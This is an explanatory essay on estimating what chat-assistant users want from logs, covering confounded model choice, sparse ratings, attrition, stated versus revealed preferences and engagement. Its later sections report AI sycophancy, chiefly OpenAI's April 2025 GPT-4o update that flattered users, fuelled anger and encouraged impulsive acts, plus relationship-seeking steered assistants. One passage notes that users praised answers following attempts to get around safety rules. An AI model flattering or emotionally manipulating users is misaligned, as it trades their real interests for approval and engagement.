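
An operator could remove this bias by assigning models at random, but that overrides people's choices, so such experiments tend to be small. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis combine a small experiment with the ordinary log, which is large but contains users who chose their own models, and a replay of stored prompts through every model.

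Their causal graph has five parts: the prompt, the model, the answer, the outcome (such as whether the user accepts the answer) and the user's hidden state, such as expertise. The log misleads because the hidden state influences both the choice of model and the outcome. The problem is solvable because the graph assumes that the hidden state doesn't affect what a given model writes in reply to a given prompt, and that the model affects the outcome only through its answer. The second assumption would fail if users rated the same text higher because they trusted the model's brand.

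Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under these and a few other assumptions, the value of model a on prompt x is

value(x, a) = Σ P(m | x, a) × r(x, m)

where the sum runs over possible answers m, P(m | x, a) is how often the model writes answer m on replay, and r(x, m) is the average outcome for that answer in the experiment. Suppose users in the experiment accept 80% of step-by-step answers to a prompt and 50% of one-line answers. A model that writes steps 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%, and a model that writes them 40% of the time is worth 62%. Averaging over prompts gives each model's overall value.

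The log does not appear in the formula. Even an unlimited log could not replace the experiment, because users in the log chose the model whose answers they saw. If A and B wrote the same sentence, the experts who chose A would still accept it less often than the novices who chose B.

A large enough experiment could also compare the models without a replay, since random assignment makes their average outcomes comparable. With 20 models and 20 ratings, however, each model gets one rating on average. Replay lets the analyst use every rating to score similar answers from all the models. To reduce the remaining error, the analyst can use thousands of logged outcomes to roughly estimate which features of an answer users like, then correct that estimate with the experiment. If the correction is too weak, some of the log's bias remains.

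### Why long conversations break the method

Several of the assumptions concern the experiment. It must assign models at random, and its prompts must come from the same population as the prompts the operator cares about. Users must react to a given answer the same way inside and outside the experiment. The replay must reproduce what each model would have written, and the experiment must contain the same kinds of answers.

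The most restrictive assumption is that generation is single-round and stateless, so the user's characteristics can affect the answer only through the recorded prompt. An assistant that remembers a user's job can still satisfy this assumption if the operator stores that memory along with the prompt. A long conversation violates it because the user's later messages depend on both their hidden state and the earlier answers.

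Suppose a user gets a page of text from model A and replies, "Shorter, please." An analyst who replays the conversation with model B will send B the same reply, even if B's first answer was only two sentences long. The user might have asked B for more detail, or said nothing. The final answer also depends on the user's skill. If experts tend to use A, and they notice mistakes and ask for corrections, A's final answers will be better partly because of who uses it.

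One workaround is to treat the whole conversation so far as the prompt and replay only the next reply. This measures the value of one reply at a point that an earlier model and user had already reached. It cannot show whether the conversation would have gone better with B from the start, and it leaves out users who had given up by then. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their results to single answers and leave longer interactions to future work.

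### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six estimators on summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 news articles. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weighted these qualities differently. They drew simulated logs and experiments from this pool, varying the sizes of the logs and experiments, the scoring rule and how strongly a user's hidden type affected the choice of model, for a total of 48 settings.

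Each estimator recommended a system for held-out articles. Its regret is how far the recommended system's summary scored below the best available summary.

| How the estimator uses the data | Average rank | Regret above the best method in each setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pools log and experiment, with weights chosen by testing on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 8.8% |
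| Starts from the log and corrects it with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Starts from the log and pools both sources to fit what it missed | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learns a simplified description of answers from the log, then scores it with the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Surprisingly, the log alone came second, but this doesn't show that confounding is harmless. The hidden type had no effect on the choice of model in a sixth of the settings. The simulated users also disagreed only about how important four qualities were, and real experts and novices may disagree much more. A biased estimate can still pick a good system if the bias is small compared with the differences between systems.

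The log was most useful when the experiment was tiny. With 2,000 logged outcomes and 20 experimental ones, the experiment-only method had a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 experimental outcomes, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121. A separate simulation, where the true value of every answer was known, gave a similar result. With 20,000 logged outcomes and 20 experimental ones, pooling did better at every level of confounding, but with 100 experimental outcomes, the experiment alone did better at every level except zero.

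The ranking also depended on what counted as a good outcome. In a second test, on patches for real software bugs, the last method in the table did best when the score depended on how small and focused a patch was. It had learned its description of patches from features like these. As more of the score depended on whether the patch fixed the bug, the methods that used the log's outcomes overtook it. Most of the gaps between the best two methods were tiny, so an operator would still need a live experiment to confirm a choice.

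### When users write their own prompts

Assigning answers at random doesn't remove all the confounding, because users still choose what to ask. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score jargon highly for all users.

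If the log recorded who was an expert, the analyst could study experts and novices separately. This requires overlap, meaning that each kind of user sometimes encounters each kind of prompt and answer. Suppose every expert in the opening example had chosen A and every novice B. The log would show A at 60% and B at 80%, and the analyst could not learn what experts think of B, however much data the log contained.

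Features of the answers can also lack overlap when they are strongly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers that differed in truthfulness and instruction-following. The simulated preference gave these qualities weights of one quarter and three quarters, but the training data included only the text and which answer was preferred. Models trained on answers in which the two qualities were uncorrelated picked the preferred answer 64.5% of the time in a test where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.9 (it is 0.63 in the full dataset), accuracy in that test fell to 57.8%. Accuracy barely changed on new answers with the same correlation as in training (69.3% against 67.6%), so an operator who tested only on such answers would have missed the problem.

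A second experiment used HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. In one part of the dataset, people asked for help and judged answers by helpfulness, while in the other they tried to provoke harmful replies and judged answers by harmlessness. Earlier researchers had added artificial labels to each part, based on the other part's standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how closely a user's goal matched the type of prompt that user wrote.

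When goal and prompt type matched perfectly, as in the original data, the reward models did well on familiar combinations of the two. On unfamiliar combinations, such as judging the helpfulness of a reply to a harmful request, all of them scored just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mixed cases. A model with a separate output for each goal did better than one that took the goal as an extra input. Training it to discard clues about the user's goal from its description of the text helped further, especially when goal and prompt type were closely linked.

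These models were given each user's goal, which a real log doesn't contain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices or inferring goals from their history. They also suggest deliberately collecting the combinations that ordinary use rarely produces, and note that data from several environments can sometimes make up for weaker assumptions. A natural experiment might help in this way if it exposed experts and novices to the same kinds of answer.

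### Ratings that few people leave

Most users never rate an answer. Suppose 5% of users do, and 80% of them approve. Satisfied raters are then 4% of all users. If all the users who didn't rate disapproved, overall approval would be 4%, and if they all approved, it would be 99%. Without further assumptions, the log is consistent with any figure in between, which economists call partial identification. A larger log wouldn't narrow this range, because the range is as wide as the share of users who don't rate.

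An assumption about who stays silent can narrow the range a great deal. The odds of approval (the number who approve divided by the number who don't) follow the rule

odds among all users = odds among raters × (share of dissatisfied users who rate / share of satisfied users who rate)

The odds of approval among raters are 80 to 20, or 4. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, true approval is 80%. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, the odds among all users are 12 and true approval is 92%. An operator who is sure only that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate can conclude that true approval is between 80% and 99%.

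That assumption is common, though the evidence for it is indirect. In logs from the coding assistant Cider Chat, *Reading Between the Lines* found extremely negative messages in about 0.2% of turns and extremely positive ones in about 0.03%. The difference may arise because users speak up more readily when they are annoyed, or because the assistant angered them more often than it delighted them.

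Under the same rule, raw ratings rank two models correctly if the ratio of the two rating shares is the same for both, because the ratio then multiplies both models' odds equally. But a model's behavior can change who rates. Users in the *CharacterFlywheel* logs, for example, tended not to rate clarifying questions.

### Weighting the ratings that exist

Inverse-probability weighting, used earlier to correct for drafts shown with unequal odds, can also correct for some groups rating more often than others. Suppose programmers rate 100 of 1,000 answers and approve of 60, while people who chat for fun rate 20 of 1,000 answers and approve of 18. The raw approval rate is 78 out of 120, or 65%. Each rating from a programmer stands for 10 answers and each rating from a person chatting for fun stands for 50, so the weighted rate is (60 × 10 + 18 × 50) / 2,000 = 75%.

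The operator's software set the odds for the drafts, but here the analyst has to estimate the odds of rating from users' behaviour, and can compare only groups that the log distinguishes. The correction works if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to rate. If dissatisfied users in both groups are three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, true approval is about 89%, and weighting has removed less than half of the error. No weight can represent a group that never rates, and a group that rarely rates makes the estimate unstable. For example, one more thumbs-down from a chatter would lower the estimate by 2 points, compared with 0.3 points for one from a programmer.

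Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, use a related method that sorts conversations into topics, estimates approval within each topic and weights the topics by their share of all conversations. Where a topic has few ratings, the estimate also uses information from the other topics. They cite a deployed system with a raw approval of 34% and a corrected estimate of 83%. By the rule above, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to rate as satisfied users to produce that gap.

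They tested several versions of the method on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores in place of users' true opinions and simulated users who decided whether to rate. The raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the bias. Versions with little prior information about response rates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough knowledge of those rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

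The versions without this knowledge failed because different combinations of quality and response rates produce the same log. Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic lead to 40 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Perhaps 800 users were satisfied and 5% of everyone rated. Or perhaps only 500 were satisfied, and 8% of them rated, compared with 2% of the others. Both cases produce the same counts, so an operator can't work out from the counts alone how much more or less readily dissatisfied users rate than satisfied ones. Morandi and Viswanathan, however, say that operators can get the information they need from the feedback channel itself, without knowing the true quality of any answer.

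A survey of randomly chosen users would be more reliable. If 60% of them reply, the range of possible approval rates is 40 points wide instead of 95, without any assumptions about those who don't reply. The operator could also use the replies to estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users normally leave ratings.

Copying has the same problem, since it depends on a user's disposition to act as well as their opinion. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how many users fall into each of the four combinations of opinion and disposition. If 70% of users like a certain kind of answer and 40% are disposed to copy, then 28% copy it. The other 72% include the 42% of users who liked the answer but didn't copy it, so the method treats an uncopied answer as having a 58% chance (42/72) of being a success.

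They prove that this gives an unbiased reward model if the estimated chances are right. These chances are hard to estimate, because a copy rate of 28% would also result if 40% of users liked the answer and 70% were disposed to copy. The method produced accurate reward models in tests with simulated copying, but those tests cannot measure how well it separates the two explanations in a real log.

### Reading feedback from what people type

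Liu and colleagues sorted users' messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M into praise, no feedback and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, asking for clarification, pointing out a mistake without saying how to fix it, and pointing out a mistake and saying how to fix it.

The researchers labelled 109 conversations themselves and then prompted GPT-4o-mini to do the same. On full conversations, the model found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had counted as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message was feedback, but less well on which kind.

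Feedback depended on more than the quality of the answer. In the hand-labelled LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 from the fifth message onwards. Praise was rare. People who are happy with the first answer have less reason to continue, so people with a problem probably send a disproportionate share of the later messages.

Praise was also a poor guide to what a model should do. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read these prompts and found that users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing. In LMSYS, whose users often came to test models, many of the praised answers followed attempts to get around a model's safety rules. In WildChat, praise more often followed specific, demanding requests, the opposite of the pattern for prompt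 quality in LMSYS. Training a model to earn praise would therefore have different effects depending on which log was used.

The researchers then tested whether criticism could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn criticism, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt and the criticism. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers and scored them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat data.

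| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised prompts | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Random prompts worked about as well as criticised ones, so most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model. Using the content of the criticism helped both models on the short questions but hurt them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

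Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies partly in using language models as judges. They had two models revise 1,000 criticised answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a strong language model comparing the two revisions preferred the fixed one just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

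These figures also depend on a language model's judgments of whether each problem had been fixed, and those judgments agreed poorly with human annotators' on the real conversations. They agreed well in a cleaner test, where the researchers had planted the errors themselves. In that test, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. Feedback clearly contains useful information, but it's uncertain how much of the disappointing result on WildBench came from biased scoring.

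Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the feedback in real conversations applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal requirement. If an analyst treats that follow-up as evidence of a bad answer, a model popular with vegans will look worse than it is.

### Habits from earlier models

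Users bring habits from past conversations. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, identified by their scrambled network addresses. They separated what each opening message asked for from how the user phrased it. Users kept bringing new kinds of tasks, about two for every three sessions. Their phrasing settled much faster, averaging two to four distinct styles after about five sessions. This trend almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's sessions, so it was not just a result of counting more sessions.

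Users kept to their own styles instead of converging on one good style, and they tended to reuse words from their first five sessions. People who had written "please" early on used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such words, people who used a word early were 6 to 49 times as likely as others to use it later. For a comma or the letter b, which have little to do with how someone approaches an assistant, the ratio was about 2.

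This association doesn't prove that early sessions cause later habits, and Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim. A polite person will say "please" from the start and keep saying it. The researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each user their own baseline tendency to use each word, and the association remained strong. But such a model usually assumes that the baseline is unrelated to whether the user said the word early, which may be false if some people are simply more polite.

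There is also some evidence that changing models disturbs these habits. Among 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing differed between their last GPT-3.5 sessions and their first GPT-4 sessions about as much as it differs among a new user's early attempts. However, these users chose to switch, perhaps because their tasks had changed.

If early experience does shape later prompts, past conditions confound any comparison of today's models. Suppose people who started with model A have learned to write prompts that suit it. They accept 80% of A's answers and 70% of B's, while newcomers accept 70% of A's and 75% of B's. The experienced users' history with A makes them likely both to keep using it and to rate it highly. Analysts can't correct for this with a log that covers only the current month.

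Assigning models at random would remove the confounding, but users would keep their habits. If three quarters of this week's users started with A, the experiment would favour A by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25 points. That result is correct for them, but it would be wrong for a service whose future users will mostly be newcomers, and perhaps for the experienced users too once they get used to B.

### Users who leave

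Logs collect no further data about users who leave, so average acceptance can rise even when a service gets worse. Suppose a service has 500 easily pleased users, who accept 90% of its answers, and 500 demanding users, who accept 50%, for an average of 70%. An update then makes the answers worse, and acceptance falls by 5 points in each group. Over the next month, 50 of the easily pleased users and 300 of the demanding ones leave. Acceptance among the remaining 650 is (450 × 85 + 200 × 45) / 650, or about 73%. The operator sees an improvement of about 3 points, although the update made every user's experience worse.

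The analyst can avoid this mistake by following everyone who was present before the update and counting departures as an outcome alongside acceptance. The bounds from the section on ratings also apply here. If the 350 missing users could have accepted anything from none to all of the answers, acceptance for the original 1,000 lies between 47% and 82%. This range includes the true figure of 65% but is too wide to show whether the update helped or hurt.

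Weighting can give a better estimate if earlier records distinguish the two groups. Nine tenths of the easily pleased users stayed, so each one who stayed counts as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 people. Four tenths of the demanding users stayed, so each of those counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5. The weighted average is 65%, the correct figure. As with ratings, this assumes that the people who stayed resemble those in the same group who left.

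Departures also complicate Zhu and colleagues' finding that users whose first few prompts varied more in style went on to use the service for longer. For each increase of 0.1 in the study's measure of variety, the expected remaining time rose by 58% to 77%. Experimenting may help people discover what the assistant can do, but someone with many uses for an assistant would probably both write more varied prompts and stay longer, so teaching new users to vary their phrasing might achieve nothing.

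Zhu and colleagues also had to exclude anyone with three sessions or fewer, since so few sessions can't show a habit forming. WildChat contains no ratings, and its users could leave without giving a reason. Some users who seem to have left may only have changed network address, and on other services some may have opted out of having their data used. Weighting helps little with people who did give up after one or two bad answers, because they left almost no record to estimate their likelihood of staying from.

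## Is what users choose what they want?

An analyst who has solved all these problems of selection may know exactly how a change to an assistant affects users' behaviour without knowing whether it helps them. Suppose a maths tutoring service moves its "full solution" button next to its "hint" button, and in a randomised test this raises the share of students who ask for full solutions from 40% to 70%. Perhaps the students wanted to finish their homework and the old layout slowed them down, or perhaps they wanted to learn and the new layout tempts them to skip the work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, raises the question of which preference should take priority when people's behaviour conflicts with what they would endorse on reflection.

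### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle whether people choose what they want. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. The person's behaviour, or policy, is p(R) = π, and the analyst sees only π.

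Take a student who always asks for the full solution. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To finish her homework | She picks what serves her goal |
| To learn calculus | She gives in to temptation |
| Nothing (every outcome is worth zero) | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| To ask for full solutions, for its own sake | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
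| To avoid asking for full solutions | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The proof takes one line. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

Varying the conditions doesn't solve this problem. Cao and colleagues could identify a reward function from two sets of conditions because they assumed people choose according to the logit model. Without such an assumption, the strange explanations fit every new observation too. If the student switches to hints before an exam, we can still say she hates hints before exams and always picks what she hates.

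Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. By this measure, the last three rows of the table are about as simple as any explanation can be. A program that describes a sensible goal and planner already contains enough information to generate the behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into one of the strange explanations. A few lines can also reverse the signs of both the goal and the planner, so a sensible explanation is no simpler than its exact opposite.

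They also argue, less formally, that a realistic explanation must be longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine.

An operator that only wants to forecast usage doesn't need to know which of the five explanations is right, because they all lead to the same forecasts. But it matters to an operator that wants to help users, which should make full solutions easier to reach if the first explanation is right and harder if the second is. Whatever the operator does, some goal that fits the users' behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation can't supply. They add that people judge each other's mistakes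 all the time and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### Assuming a particular kind of error

The logit model assumes that errors are random. This assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the model can't distinguish a student who gives in to temptation every evening from one who prefers full solutions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who built specific biases into the model, such as overvaluing the present, and inferred the biases and the preferences together.

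Suppose a full solution saves a student effort worth 4 on the day she uses it, while a hint produces learning worth 6 by the exam. If she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, on Thursday evening she compares 4 with 3 and takes the full solution. If she has to choose on Monday for Thursday, both benefits are in the future, so she halves both, compares 2 with 3 and picks the hint. A student without this bias who values the learning at only 3 would pick the full solution on both days. So the Monday choice distinguishes a student who is tempted from one who doesn't care much about learning.

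This works only if her error is overvaluing the present. She may instead pick the hint on Monday because she doesn't yet know how tired she will be on Thursday, in which case her later choice is better informed. Even if she does overvalue the present, treating Monday's plan as what she really wants is a judgement that her choices can't confirm.

Analysts can use other evidence, such as what people say they want or how they judge the result a week later. This also requires assuming that people's reports are free of at least some of the errors in their choices.

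### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Assuming that users want what they choose can do harm even when an operator cares only about its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the operator to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it, although the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

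In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as videos in a feed. The user has a reflective self, which weighs pros and cons, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average. Looking at each item also means giving up W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. Once the reflective self loses interest, it wants to leave, but after each item the impulsive self carries on with probability p.

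The interested phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. The impulsive phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and each one costs W. So for someone who visits,

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

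| q (lasting interest) | p (pull of the next item) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | User stays away | 0 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the first four rows, only p changes. Each extra item in a visit lowers the user's benefit by one unit, so length and benefit always add up to 10. The longest visit that users will accept therefore gives them no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any q, v and W, provided that v is greater than W and only p changes. An operator that keeps raising p to lengthen sessions will see them grow steadily longer until its users suddenly quit.

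The last row shows why the operator may not notice the problem. Better content can also produce visits of eight items, but with a benefit of 8 instead of 2, so the average session length is the same in both cases.

More use can be a good sign, even when the impulsive self is involved. Suppose items that are harder to resist are also better, so that v = 2 + p. The benefit then rises until visits last about 6 items, so engagement is a good guide up to that point. Beyond it, the benefit falls, reaching zero when visits last about 14.5 items. Both cases are simple examples in the paper, whose more general results identify the ranges of content in which maximising engagement fails to maximise users' benefit.

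Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say analysts need. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that people correctly foresee how much they will benefit from a visit. People who are too optimistic could keep coming back to a service that makes them worse off.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

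Twitter's own randomised tests found that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when they saw the newest tweets first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether people also preferred the tweets the algorithm chose.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from. They answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

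| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Author expressed hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Participants thus valued the algorithm's choices only slightly more overall, and its political choices less. We would expect roughly this result if the algorithm partly served users' impulses, but a survey taken at one moment can't prove that it did. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

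Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and partisan content than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's considered answers can therefore contain biases of their own, although the ten tweets came from a pool of only about 20, half of which the algorithm had picked.

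### The update that users liked

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

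OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It also says that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the assistant's memory of past conversations can make flattery worse. It doesn't say how much each change contributed.

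Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and showed the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version.

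The A/B test appears to have worked, since people who tried the model liked it. OpenAI's mistake was to treat that as proof that the model was good for them. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process, said that personality problems could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and planned an optional early test phase in which users could comment before launch.

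OpenAI judged the behaviour against its own published principles, so its account doesn't show that most users, on reflection, wanted a less flattering assistant. Some people choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have chosen well if they wanted company, but probably not if they wanted advice.

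### Past choices or written instructions?

If behaviour is an uncertain guide to what people want, an assistant could ask them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works for choices between lotteries. Their 267 American participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because their bonuses depended on either the agent's choices or their own.

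Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted correctly.

| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Two past choices from the harder problems were enough to match the written instructions. The AI-written instructions succeeded, which suggests that words can convey the information but that people struggle to find the right ones. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546.

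An agent using people's past choices did better for 46% of people, one using their instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was smaller among people who were patient or comfortable with AI. It also depended on how often people broke a rule of standard economic theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure $10 to an 80% chance of $15, but prefer a 20% chance of $15 to a 25% chance of $10. The theory rules this out because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. The two agents did about equally well for people who never made such reversals, and the advantage of past choices grew by 1.5 percentage points with each reversal, out of a possible four.

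When people had to pick one of the agents, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the agent whose method suited them better, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, but when a person's choices and instructions conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

The experiment judges an agent by how well it matches people's further choices, which favours learning from past choices if people keep making the same mistakes. Some economists would call the reversals in the lottery problems mistakes, and others would call them a real dislike of risk in certain forms. An agent that reproduces them scores well either way. Ellis and Huang recognise that the comparison is harder to interpret when people's choices and statements differ because of, for example, a bias towards the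 present. Their results show which method predicts choices better, but that may not be the method that better captures what people would want on reflection.

The same limit applies to *DRACULA* (2026), which studied AI agents that do research. When a model suggested steps for an agent to take, users selected 86% of the suggestions it based on their earlier choices and 74% of those it based on their descriptions of an ideal agent.

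### Which deserves more trust?

The argument for inferring what users want from their choices is that people often can't describe their preferences well and may never think of the features that drive their ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026), 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

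People who said they valued a quality did give higher ratings to models that other people saw as strong on it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on the text-based measures. Someone who says "I want clear answers" may be telling the truth, and the analyst's formula for clarity may be wrong.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, give the case against automatically trusting people's choices over what they say they want. People who believe that life is priceless still forget to wear seatbelts. Economists often estimate the value of safety from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but those jobs differ in other ways, the people who take them are not typical, and most people are bad at judging small changes in risk. Asking people directly about such trade-offs avoids some of these problems.

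Users' choices and their statements about what they want can mislead for different reasons, so neither is better evidence in general. Choices seem more trustworthy when people choose often, see the results quickly and face no particular temptation, as when they pick a format for a summary. Statements deserve more weight when the benefit is immediate and the harm comes later, as with flattery or having homework done for them. Even then, asking about specific results is safer than asking about abstract qualities.

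### Users who are still finding out

So far, we have assumed that people know what they like. New users of an assistant often don't, so their early choices are partly experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like.

The answer depends on how the user learns. Suppose a user tries terse, detailed and chatty answers, then settles on detailed ones. If we know only that the user eventually does about as well as possible, we can infer from the log which style is their favourite, but not how much better it is than the others or which comes second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the full reward function in this case.

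An analyst can learn more from a user who keeps some randomness, choosing by the logit formula while their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The long-run shares of the three styles then show how far apart the styles are in value, measured in units of the noise. The user's early experiments distort these shares, but less as the record grows. For the first kind of user, a natural experiment could help. If a fault makes detailed answers unavailable for a week, users who had settled on them have to show their second choice.

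### When use changes what people want

Both of these models assume that tastes stay fixed while knowledge improves, but an assistant can change tastes too. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the AI's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship, using humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, and others avoided one. They assigned people to versions at random.

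At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People never found these versions more helpful. They felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health.

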